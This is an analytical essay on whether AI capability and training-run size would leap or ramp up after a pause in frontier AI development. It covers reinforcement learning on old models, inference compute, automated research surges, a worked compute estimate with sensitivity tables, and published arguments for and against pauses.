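A pause that began now would therefore start after developers had already made many of the gains that take the least compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, doing ten times as much of it makes the whole training run 5.5 times larger. But a developer can spread the reinforcement learning over many sites and start it on the day the pause ends, using an old base model. If post-training takes two months, the improved old model would be ready when a four-month pretraining run was half finished.

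The gain could also be larger than Grok 4's. A LessWrong commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that reinforcement learning can bring a model to world-class human skill at anything sufficiently specific, given a reasonable number of tasks and a way to grade the attempts. Developers could have both ready when the pause ends.

### More compute per answer

A model can also do better if it reasons for longer, tries several approaches or checks its work. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times the compute per answer improves performance as much as using three to ten times the compute in pretraining. The gains often level off after compute per answer has grown by a few orders of magnitude. They are largest where a computer can check the solution, as in some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

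Running a finished model for longer on each answer needs no training, so a developer could do it on the day the pause is lifted. But it could usually have done so earlier, because a ban on large training runs doesn't prevent it. If a developer's stock of compute grew 17.6-fold over a three-year pause, it could produce the same number of answers with 17.6 times as much compute for each. By Ord's figures, that is worth a four- to eighteenfold increase in pretraining, but customers would have received the benefit gradually as the chips arrived.

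Lifting the pause adds a jump only if the rules had restricted how companies used their models. For example, a company ordered to use all its compute for outside customers couldn't use its best model for its own research. When the order ended, the company could give that work as many chips as it was willing to take from customers.

Longer answers also reduce the number of tasks the same chips can handle. If each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, they can handle only 1% as many. Ord thinks the first systems to match people at a job this way might cost more than the people do. Developers can reduce the cost by training a model on the expensive answers, which is reportedly how OpenAI used o1 to make o3. They can then repeat the process with the better model, but each round adds post-training time.

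### Davidson's calculation

The fourth route could bring a far larger jump than the others. If AI systems can do AI research, a developer can run more of them as its compute grows, and they may produce better AI systems that speed up the research again. Researchers often call this an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work) from 2030 to 2040. Its agreement would hold back software progress from about 2030, five years before the full pause that Gan analyses, while compute keeps growing. Davidson worked out how much faster a surge would be if the agreement collapsed.

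| | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude added since 2030 | 3 years × 0.7 = 2.1 | 2.1 + (1 year × 0.7) + (6 years × 0.2) = 4.0 |
| Compute compared with 2030 | About 100 times | About 10,000 times |
| Speed-up, at fivefold per tenfold increase | 5² = 25 | 5⁴ = 625, or about 600 |

A surge that would have taken a year with the compute of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. This result depends on several assumptions:

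- **Compute grows as it does in the scenario.** Growth after 2034 is 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and Davidson uses the middle of the range. The two ends would change the figure for 2040 to about 240 or 1,640.
- **The project that starts the surge keeps its share of the world's compute.** In Plan A the American share falls from 80% before the agreement to 35% in 2040. An American project's compute would then grow about 4,400-fold instead of 10,000-fold, for a speed-up of about 350.
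- **The compute can move to research at once.** Many chips will be serving customers, and some may need refitting. If only half are available, the speed-up in 2033 is about 15 instead of 25.
- **AI systems can already do the research.** Plan A assumes this, since it stops software progress on the brink of a surge.
- **Every tenfold increase in compute brings the same fivefold speed-up.** The calculation for 2040 applies this four times in a row.

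Davidson's one-year starting length is also an assumption, used as an example, so the multipliers are more informative than the number of days.

### Where the fivefold figure comes from

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes the surge six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding, the surge is about five times slower. Davidson applies this estimate in reverse, to an increase in compute.

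In the project's model, a company with a tenth of the compute trains its models at a tenth of the old rate. It can also run fewer experiments, so its software improves more slowly. But it takes longer to reach each level of capability and has better software by the time it gets there, which makes up for part of the missing compute. Let ρ be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β a measure of how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The slowdown N is then

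**N = ρ^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))**

The slowdown is about ρ if improvements hardly get harder to find (β close to zero), and it approaches ten if they get harder very quickly. With illustrative values of 3.6 for ρ and 1 for β, the slowdown is the square root of 36, or six.

The formula's results depend on uncertain inputs. The AI Futures Project polled AI researchers about how strongly software progress depends on compute for experiments, and it says most of its uncertainty is about how fast software is improving now. It ran the simulations with a modified version of its forecasting model. The December 2025 update of that model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated.

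A simpler model gives a similar figure. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that the speed of software progress rises with the square root of compute for experiments and with the number of AI researchers to the power of 0.3. Having ten times as many chips both for experiments and for running AI researchers would therefore make progress 6.3 times faster (10^0.5 × 10^0.3). This is only weak confirmation, because the model also depends on judgement, including Davidson's.

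Five or six is therefore a reasonable central guess for one tenfold step, but small errors compound over several steps. Across the AI Futures Project's interval, the speed-up would range from 12 to 64 in 2033 and from 150 to 4,100 in 2040. The estimate also covers only a single tenfold cut, and there is little reason to expect it to hold over a ten-thousandfold increase.

### Time that more chips can't shorten

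Another reader who replied to Davidson objects that more chips can't shorten some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to show a result. Researchers may find ways around most such delays, but compressing a year into a day would require getting around nearly all of them immediately.

Suppose a fixed share of the year-long surge is waiting time that more compute can't shorten, and the rest speeds up as Davidson assumes.

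| Share that can't be shortened | Surge in 2033 | Surge in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 20% | 85 days | 73 days |

With a share of 20%, the second hundredfold increase in compute saves only 11 days. That share is quite plausible if the surge needs several new models in sequence. A very large pretraining run takes at least a few weeks, and reinforcement learning on long tasks can take one to six weeks. Four three-week rounds would take up 23% of a year. Small experiments and software that works on existing models go faster, so the first gains could still arrive within days.

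The reader who was optimistic about reinforcement learning doubts that it would help much here. In this reader's view, today's models learn difficult new skills mainly through retraining, so they may produce ideas a hundred times faster than people without learning from the results any faster. A third reader replies that the models may already be technically able to design a successor or new tools that lack this weakness. None of these readers gives measurements.

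### How far a surge could go

Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress a surge could bring if compute stopped growing. They start with AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32 at first, with a median of 8.

The pace of software progress then depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the median parameter values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. But r falls as software approaches its limits, so progress starts to slow after about a sixth of the distance to those limits.

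They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The chances of the same amounts within four months are about 40% and 10%. Three years of progress at recent rates means a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which combines the effects of more compute and better software. They think progress won't average 30 times the recent pace over a year without a major change in how AI works.

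This range doesn't contradict Davidson's later figures of 25 and 600, which compare the speed of one surge with that of another. If a surge would have brought three years of progress in a year, a surge 25 times as fast would bring the same progress in two weeks. In the 2025 model, doubling the initial speed makes the whole surge twice as fast, but the surge still reaches the same limits. More compute would therefore make the surge much faster but not necessarily much larger. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the distance to those limits is largely guesswork.

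The usual objection to expecting a surge is that AI research is short of compute. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the argument that researchers have to run experiments to learn which algorithms work, so more or smarter researchers don't help much without more chips. This is a good reason to doubt a surge when the stock of compute is fixed, but a much weaker one after a long pause in which the stock has grown a hundredfold. Davidson points out that a large stock could even cause a surge that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented. Data may also run short, but according to an article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, Davidson expects that to slow a surge, not prevent it.

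### Whether AI systems can do the research yet

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested this directly by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

AI systems do better when they have a well-defined piece of code to improve. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that made part of the protein-folding program AlphaFold run over 15% better than the best human version. The engineers who set the task found the system's strategy similar to the best human ones, but better executed. The essay contrasts this with Muon, an optimiser that people invented. Muon cut the training time of a small language model by 21%, which is a gain of similar size, but it required a new idea.

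These results suggest that AI systems could not do the whole job in mid-2026, but they are weaker evidence about what a large stock of compute could achieve. A developer could run thousands of attempts at a new training method, measure each result itself, and keep the best for a larger trial. The models are also improving quickly, so a result from July 2026 is a poor guide to a pause that starts several years later.

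The timing of a surge therefore depends on how capable AI systems are when the pause begins. If they can't yet do all of the research, the developer first needs a better model, and a surge could start only some months after the pause is lifted, if at all. If they can already do the research, as in Plan A, they could start on the first day after the pause. They might begin to improve existing models within days or weeks, but a new large model would still take months.

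## A worked estimate, month by month

Suppose a pause lasts from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2029, and the developer is about the size of OpenAI. In case A, the pause caps only the size of training runs, and companies keep building data centres for customers. In case B, it also freezes new AI data centres and the installation of chips. The same calculation applies to both cases and covers only the size of runs, so any gains from reinforcement learning on old models, longer answers or automated research would be additional.

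### The rule

The largest run that a developer can finish by month T is the greatest sum of usable compute over any allowed start date and duration ending at T, times utilisation:

**R(T) = u × max over s of [C(s) + C(s + 1) + … + C(T − 1)]**

Here u is utilisation, s is the month in which the run starts, and C is the FLOP the run's chips could perform in a month at peak speed. The run can't start before the pause ends or before the developer has prepared it, and its length, T − s, can't exceed the longest run the developer is willing to do.

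The arithmetic is easier in chip-months. A million H100e at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation perform about 10^27 FLOP a month (10^6 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds). A run's size in units of 10^27 FLOP is therefore roughly millions of chips multiplied by months of training.

If no chips join after the start, all the terms in the sum are equal, and the developer has to choose between more months and more chips. Suppose it wants the largest run it can finish by month 12 and won't train for longer than nine months. In case A, it could start on the first day with 18.9 million H100e and finish 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP in month 9. If it waits three months, it can start with 24 million and finish 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP in month 12. Waiting longer would make the run smaller, because the extra chips wouldn't make up for the lost training time.

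### The inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock when the pause begins | 7 million H100e | Forecast of OpenAI's power at the end of 2026, converted to chips |
| Last run before the pause | 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 3 months | Size extrapolated from Grok 4, length assumed |
| No-pause trend | Fivefold a year | Estimated since 2020, assumed to continue |
| Growth of the stock, case A | 2.6-fold a year | World growth in the latest year, assumed for this developer during and after the pause |
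| Growth of the stock, case B | None until month 12, then 2.6-fold a year | Assumed, from the 8 to 16 months that recent campuses took to open a first cluster |
| Usable share of the stock | 40% | Assumed, for a developer with a working network between sites |
| Utilisation | 40% | Assumed, the middle of the typical range |
| Longest pretraining run | 9 months | Assumed, near the limit beyond which waiting is better |
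| Chips added during a run | None | Assumed |
| Preparation after lifting | None, and the first attempt works | Assumed |
| End of pretraining to first internal use | 1¼ months | Assumed: half of a two-month post-training, plus a week of review |
| First internal use to public release | 3½ months | Assumed, from the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 |

At these rates, the developer in case A has 47 million H100e when the pause is lifted, and the one in case B still has 7 million. Case A isn't far from existing plans. It puts the stock at 18 million H100e at the end of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for that year, according to Epoch AI, is "low double-digit" gigawatts. Twelve gigawatts of GB200s would be about 14 million H100e, and newer chips do more per watt.

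The 40% share, which means 18.9 million H100e working on one model, depends much more on the network. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. If the record for a single site kept growing 3.3-fold a year from there, it would reach about 12 million by the time the pause is lifted. The developer would still have to connect at least two sites of record size, and probably more after a ban on large runs.

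### The largest run at each date

For a run that finishes in month 6 of case A, the calculation is 47.3 million chips × 40% × 6 months, or 114 million chip-months, which gives 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for the other dates. Its first column counts months from when the pause is lifted, and a run counts as finished when pretraining ends.

| Run finishes | First internal use | Public release | Largest run, case A (FLOP) | Largest run, case B (FLOP) |
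|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 (March 2029) | May 2029 | August 2029 | 5.7 × 10^28 | 8.4 × 10^27 |
| Month 6 (June 2029) | August 2029 | November 2029 | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| Month 12 (December 2029) | February 2030 | May 2030 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.5 × 10^28 |
| Month 24 (December 2030) | February 2031 | May 2031 | 5.6 × 10^29 | 3.2 × 10^28 |
| Month 36 (December 2031) | February 2032 | May 2032 | 1.5 × 10^30 | 8.3 × 10^28 |

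In case B, the developer could finish the month-12 run in month 9, because it gets no new chips in between. From month 24 on, its runs stay 17.6 times smaller than those in case A. This gap equals three years of 2.6-fold annual growth, two lost to the pause and one to waiting for construction.

The next table gives the same runs as multiples of the last run before the pause. "Resumed" means growth restarts from that run at the old fivefold rate.

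| Month | No-pause trend | Resumed | Case A | Case B | Case A is short of the trend by | Case B is short of the trend by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 1.5 | 14 | 2.1 | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| 6 | 56 | 2.2 | 28 | 4.2 | 2.0-fold | 13-fold |
| 12 | 125 | 5 | 54 | 6.3 | 2.3-fold | 20-fold |
| 24 | 625 | 25 | 141 | 8.0 | 4.4-fold | 78-fold |
| 36 | 3,125 | 125 | 366 | 21 | 8.5-fold | 150-fold |

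Both cases are technically ramps, but case A begins with a 28-fold jump within six months and comes within a factor of two of the trend, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in several of the inputs. Case B begins with a fourfold jump and never comes close to the trend.

Case B also shows that training scale can fall below the resumed-growth path, which rises fivefold a year. The developer is ahead of that path for about the first 14 months because it can give training a larger share of its chips and train for longer, but it can do each only once. After that, its runs grow no faster than its stock of chips, and it falls behind.

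### The gap to be closed

Two years of fivefold annual growth multiply the largest run by 25, so that is the increase needed to return to the trend on the day of lifting. The trend keeps rising while a run is under way, so the required increase reaches 37-fold after three months and 56-fold after six. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, so a run on the trend at lifting would cost about 12 times as much as the last one before the pause.

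The developer can get the increase from three places. For a run that finishes in month 6:

| Source of the increase | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the stock | 6.8 | 1 |
| Larger share for training (19% to 40%) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Longer run (3 to 6 months) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 4.2 |
| Needed to regain the trend | 56 | 56 |

The last two sources can together give at most about a 16-fold increase, because going from 19% of the chips to all of them is a 5.3-fold increase and going from three months to nine is threefold. That rules out a leap in case B. Even if the developer used every chip it owns or rents on one model for nine months, it would still be 5.3-fold short of the trend.

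The pause may not be the cause of the shortfall in case A. An on-trend three-month run ending the day the pause lifted would have needed 33 million H100e, nearly 90% of the chips the developer had when the run would have started. By month 6, an on-trend three-month run would need more chips than the developer has. If the chip stock grows only 2.6-fold a year, run size could not have kept growing fivefold a year beyond about 2029, with or without a pause.

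A fairer comparison is with a developer that never paused but had the same chips. If it also used 40% of them for six months, it would finish the same run in June 2029 as the developer in case A. By this comparison, case A is a complete leap. This somewhat understates how far the pause set the developer back, because two more years of new models would have brought in money and experience. An estimator should still make both comparisons, since the first depends on a trend that may not continue until 2029.

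### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone. The figures show the factor by which the largest run falls short of the trend, so a figure below 1 means the run is ahead of the trend. All the changed values are assumed.

| Change | Case A, month 6 | Case B, month 6 | Case B, month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 13 | 78 |
| Usable share 15% | 5.2 | 35 | 208 |
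| Usable share 80% | 0.98 | 6.7 | 39 |
| Lead time 6 months | 2.0 | 13 | 48 |
| Lead time 24 months | 2.0 | 13 | 99 |
| No run longer than 3 months | 3.1 | 27 | 145 |
| First attempt fails, losing 4 months | 4.3 | 40 | 78 |
| New chips join during the run | 1.5 | 13 | 53 |
| Utilisation 25% | 3.1 | 21 | 125 |
| Stock grew 1.5-fold a year during the pause | 5.9 | – | – |
| Stock grew fourfold a year during the pause | 0.8 | – | – |
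| Trend grows 3.6-fold a year | 0.9 | 5.9 | 21 |
| Last run was a third as large | 0.7 | 4.4 | 26 |

Nothing in the table turns case B into a leap. In case A, four of the changes do.

The usable share has to reach 79%, which is hard to imagine for six months outside a national emergency. The developer can also finish on the trend if it uses only 54% of its chips but trains for nine months and adds new sites to the run as they open. A developer that never linked its sites can use only 15% of its chips, which makes its run five times too small. Whether the developer laid fibre between its sites during the pause is therefore one of the most useful things to find out.

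The developer's stock of compute would have to grow at least 3.7-fold a year during the pause. OpenAI's grew that fast in 2024 and 2025, but partly because OpenAI took a larger share of the world's compute. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, fourfold growth would raise this developer's share from about 17% to about 40% in two years. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain share, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. That seems unlikely while no developer is allowed to release a larger model. A weak market for old models could easily slow growth instead, and at 1.5-fold a year the first run would be about six times too small.

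The two remaining changes affect the trend against which the run is judged. The same run would count as a leap if the trend had slowed to less than 3.8-fold a year, or if the last run before the pause was at most half as large as the extrapolation suggests. The second is quite possible, because developers no longer disclose the sizes of their runs. A smaller last run would lower the trend and would also mean that the developer had more unused room to expand when the pause began.

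The length of the first training run makes only a modest difference to how far it falls short of the trend. In case A, the shortfall on the day the run finishes is 2.6-fold for a three-month run, 2.0-fold for six or nine months, and 2.2-fold for twelve months. It is at least 1.9-fold for a run of any length.

Lead time doesn't affect the first run in either case, but it determines how long runs in case B are limited to the size of the old stock. The sites Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so it is reasonable to consider a wide range of lead times. Even with a lead time of six months, the developer in case B would be short by a factor of nearly 50 after two years.

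A failed first attempt looks serious in the table mainly because only two months remain before month 6. If the developer restarts in month 4 and trains for a full six months, it finishes in month 10, 2.4-fold short of the trend. The failure then delays the run by four months but barely reduces its size. A long preparation is worse. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed order to use all compute for serving customers, the developer might have the same stock as in case A but could not rehearse training. If it then needs a year to prepare, a six-month run finishes in month 18 and falls 3.8-fold short.

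Utilisation is less certain than usually assumed, because nobody has trained a model on 19 million H100e. Denain and Wu assumed only 15–35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies, partly because their chips have slower memory and connections. A run of 10^29 FLOP on better hardware could fall in the same range because of its size alone. At 25% utilisation, case A falls short by a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.0.

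### Common errors

The easiest way to overestimate the jump is to count announced sites as running ones. OpenAI announced that its Milam County and Lordstown sites could grow to a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027, but Epoch AI expects Lordstown to have no more than about 0.3 gigawatts. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI's list of data centres still showed no working chips at either site. The error matters especially in case B, because a site that is empty when the freeze begins is still empty when it ends. Hyperion, for example, was due to have no chips running at the start of December 2026. Adding its planned 3.7 million H100e to the stock in case B would make every early run larger by half. The usual sign of this error is that the stock at lifting includes capacity with a completion date after the freeze began.

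At 40% utilisation, using the chips' peak speed overstates the size of a run by a factor of 2.5. That error alone would put case A ahead of the trend in month 6. Also using the H100's 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run raises the overstatement to a factor of five. An estimate can be checked by dividing the run size by the number of chips and the number of seconds, which should give about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100e, not the figure on the specification sheet.

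Customers' compute often gets counted twice. According to Epoch AI, including the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 50%. Shared sites cause the same problem. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, so an estimator who assigns all of it to SpaceXAI can't also assign part of it to Anthropic. One sign of double counting is a set of totals that exceeds the world's supply. For example, the five largest owners hold over 70% of AI compute and the five leading developers use somewhat less than half, which adds up to more than 100% because these are largely the same chips. Another sign is a budget in which training takes 80% of the chips but revenue from customers stays the same.

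Case A's month-6 model would finish training in June 2029 but probably not reach the public until November, though the developer's staff would have been using it since August. Treating the end of training as the release date can also distort the comparison with the trend, because lists of past models usually give publication dates. The trend rises 1.9-fold in the 4¾ months between the end of pretraining and release, which is almost as much as the shortfall in case A. Denain and Wu avoid this kind of mismatch by comparing each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. An estimator can use either date, provided it is the same one for both the run and the trend.

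Finally, capability doesn't rise in proportion to the size of a training run. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, gives a rough idea of how the two are related. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year throughout, so a 28-fold increase equals 2.1 years of growth, or about 12 points at the slower rate and 29 at the faster one. The faster rate includes gains from reinforcement learning that a larger pretraining run would not bring by itself.

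Sometimes the gain is even smaller. Transformer quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

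## Arguments and precedents on both sides

Some published arguments about overhang assume that chips accumulate during a pause, as in case A, while others assume that investment in chips mostly stops, which leads to something closer to case B. Much of the disagreement about whether training scale would jump after a pause comes from these different assumptions, which writers on both sides often leave unstated.

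### The case for a dangerous leap

Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, made one of the best-known arguments against a pause in 2023. She thinks researchers learn how to make AI systems safe mainly by working with real models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she argues, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and most of their theories failed. In her view, a pause would bring those conditions back while chips and methods kept improving, so capability would rise very fast after the pause, when researchers had little recent experience to draw on.

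Belrose opposes both partial and global pauses. She expects a pause that only some countries join to do harm without stopping development, and she sees roughly a 30–40% chance that enforcing a global pause leads to tyranny. She gives this danger more weight than a fast jump in capability, so arguing that no jump would follow a pause addresses only part of her case.

Her comparison with the years before GPT-3 fits less well now than it once did. If a pause began now, researchers could spend it studying models that already do much of the engineering at leading developers. They would still have no experience with models trained with 30 or 100 times as much compute, but that part of her argument depends on training scale jumping after the pause.

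In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, describes the kind of pause most likely to end in a leap. This pause temporarily bans large training runs but lets companies keep improving algorithms and post-training and adding hardware. He thinks the end of such a ban might bring "extraordinarily fast progress", much faster than without the ban, and a more intense international race. The ban could also end unplanned, if developers found a way to scale up that the law doesn't cover or the public decided that supporters of the pause had raised a false alarm.

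Another supporter of the overhang argument expects that, while chips build up during the pause, companies will also write standard software for controlling robots, build realistic simulations for testing models and design more specialised chips. The first large model after the pause could then use all of these at once.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom lists compute overhang among the ways a pause can fail, and warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who lose years of possible life extension if superintelligence comes late. On that basis he often favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

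A brief pause leaves less overhang than a long one. At 2.6-fold growth a year, a developer's compute grows 1.6-fold in six months and 6.8-fold in two years. But Bostrom's pause would come late, when AI systems may be able to do AI research themselves. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute at that stage makes progress five times faster, so even the 1.6-fold increase from a six-month pause would make progress about 1.4 times faster.

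### The case for a ramp

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2024 LessWrong post, responds to the claim that overhang makes a pause worse than no pause. It points out that the claim requires an indirect effect of pausing to outweigh the direct effect, which is to gain time. This can happen, but anyone making the claim has to show that it does.

Suppose capability would have risen by one point a year for ten years. A pause might instead hold it at zero for nine years and let it rise by ten points in the tenth, giving people less time with each new level of capability. But the author doubts that all ten points would arrive in that last year, because a pause would reduce demand for everything that produces them. Companies would spend less on chip design, factories, research and training software, and fewer people would enter the field.

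Many of these inputs also depend on one another and must come in sequence, so developers might take nearly as long to work through them after the pause as before it. The author would be much less surprised by a sharp jump if a pause slowed only one input while the rest continued as before.

The post also gives a test for when overhang does harm. Suppose the last stretch of progress before superintelligence would have taken two years without a pause. Overhang then reduces the time people have with advanced models only if developers use it up in much less than two years. The author thinks this would have to happen within months, or a year at most, and considers that unlikely.

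The worked estimate shows how this test applies to run size. In case A, the largest run grows 28-fold within six months of the pause being lifted, and staff can use the new model about a month later. At the old rate of fivefold a year, that growth would have taken 25 months. The two-year pause therefore delays a run of that size by only five months (month 30 instead of month 25), and nobody gets to study the sizes in between. In case B, the first run is only about four times larger, equal to eleven months of the old growth, and later runs grow more slowly than before the pause. The author is right about case B, but in case A the overhang meets the test for harm.

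The argument therefore depends heavily on how much investment would fall, and that part was stronger in August 2023, when it was written. OpenAI now uses about half its compute to serve customers, and demand for inference was growing faster than supply in mid-2026. Developers would still have a reason to buy chips during a ban on large training runs, at least for a year or two. Even if their compute grew only 1.5-fold a year during the pause, the first run after it in case A would be about nine times larger than the last run before it. The argument about sequence has held up better, since developers still have to link sites, rehearse large runs and find faults before they can use the chips well.

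Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, adds a political reason to expect a ramp. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When a ban is due to end, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposes it has lost money and influence. In 1974, American scientists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Guidelines in 1975 let work resume but banned some experiments. Heninger also expects investors to lose interest during a ban and skilled people to find other careers. The investors might come back quickly, but the skilled people probably would not.

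One of Belrose's critics agreed that a sudden jump is more likely if governments stop development and then remove all limits, but said that nobody was proposing this. Supporters wanted a pause as a step towards lasting international rules. That answers an objection to their plan, but a court ruling or a country's withdrawal could still suddenly remove the limits before those rules exist.

### Restraint in stages

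Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a middle position in a 2026 essay. He supports serious efforts to restrain AI development when safety requires it, but lists overhang as one way they could do harm, because built-up progress could reach a society that hasn't adapted to it. He worries more about restraint concentrating power or giving authoritarian countries an advantage than about overhang.

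Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way for developers to show that the next step is safe enough. Overhang would matter much less under such rules, because even if developers had the chips for a hundredfold larger run, the regulator could approve a tenfold one first and wait for the results.

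The limits would also have to keep up with better methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed up that improvement. He mentions tightening the compute limits over time as one remedy.

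Tighter limits would increase the overhang, which is the gap between what developers could train and what they were allowed to train. If the legal size of a run halved every eight months while the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, this gap would grow more than sevenfold a year. Tightening limits to prevent secret progress therefore makes a sudden end to the pause more dangerous.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could restrain dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts this would work for decades. His plan reduces the danger of overhang only while the rules remain in force.

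### Gan's models and their missing delays

Li Gan's two papers from November 2026 are the most detailed models of how growing compute affects a pause. In both, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and Gan describes the speed of progress as

**speed = research productivity × √(compute used for research)**

Research productivity rises tenfold between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast. The table shows the effect after a pause at the point where AI automates software engineering. The values of 11.2 and 6.5 months follow from Gan's equation and assumptions.

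| Length of pause | Compute at the end | Research speed for the same models | Time to cross the stretch | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 11.2 months | 8.61 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months | 5.74 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 8 times | 3.6 months | – |

The last column concerns a rival country that starts six months behind the leader. Both countries pause, then the rival secretly resumes while the leader keeps to the agreement. Catch-up time is how long the rival needs to reach the level where the leader stopped.

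The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If the follower's own research speed stays constant, its catch-up time is

**T = ln(1 + u) / δ**

Here δ is 0.106, and u is the ratio of what the follower learns from the leader to what it finds out itself, initially 4.4. These values give a catch-up time of 16 months. After a two-year pause, the follower's own research is four times as fast, which lowers u to 1.1 and the catch-up time to seven months. Gan's full model gives the shorter times in the table because the follower also speeds up while catching up. Catch-up time falls by only about half, even though research speed quadruples, because extra compute doesn't help the follower learn faster from the leader.

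The agreement therefore becomes harder to maintain as compute grows, because each country has less time to respond to cheating and needs to detect it sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict when a real agreement would fail.

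In Gan's equation, every installed chip is available for research immediately. That assumption is reasonable for small experiments and for much reinforcement learning, but not for pretraining. A limit on the share of chips that can work together doesn't change the speed-up if it stays constant, because it slows research by the same proportion before and after the pause.

The next table adds some of the missing limits to Gan's equation for a two-year pause. Each row assumes that the stretch would have taken 18 months without a pause.

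| Assumption | Time to cross the stretch after lifting |
|---|---|
| Compute quadruples every year and is usable at once | 6.5 months |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year and is usable at once | 8.5 months |
| Compute quadruples every year, but the first six months bring no progress | 11 months |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold a year, and the first six months bring no progress | 13 months |
| Compute is frozen during the pause and for a year afterwards, then quadruples every year | 25 months |

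The assumption of six months without progress is pessimistic, because developers could run experiments and improve old models from the first day. Even under that assumption, the stretch takes less than 18 months in every row where chips accumulate. With a hardware freeze, it takes longer than it would have without a pause.

Restart delays can also make it harder for the leader to respond to cheating. The follower needs 5.74 months to catch up after a two-year pause, slightly less than the six months assumed earlier for one round of pretraining and post-training. A follower that needs a new large model to catch up would therefore take longer than Gan estimates. But the leader also needs time to restart, which Gan's example sets to zero. If the leader needed six months and the follower could catch up without a new large run, the leader couldn't respond in time.

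A developer could use its extra compute for safety research instead of going faster. Gan calculates that a developer restarting a year late could repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, freeing another three-eighths for safety research. It would reach every level exactly a year late. This would require no sudden jump in run size, so most of the physical limits would hardly matter. But a developer in a race would have little reason to hold back unless a regulator required it to.

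### What followed earlier stops

Heninger also looked for overhang in the history of other technologies, that is, cases where an outside event interrupted steady progress and rapid growth then returned the technology to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies, and found only one partial example, in land speed records.

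This is weaker evidence against a leap than it sounds. Outside events rarely stop a technology for years and then let it resume freely, so most of the graphs could not have shown overhang even if it always followed such a stop. It is more useful to look at what happened to the necessary capacity in the few somewhat similar cases.

| What stopped | Capacity during the stop | What followed |
|---|---|---|
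| Land speed records, 1939 to 1963, apart from one in 1947 | Grew: engines improved for aircraft | Two years of rapid progress, nearly back to trend |
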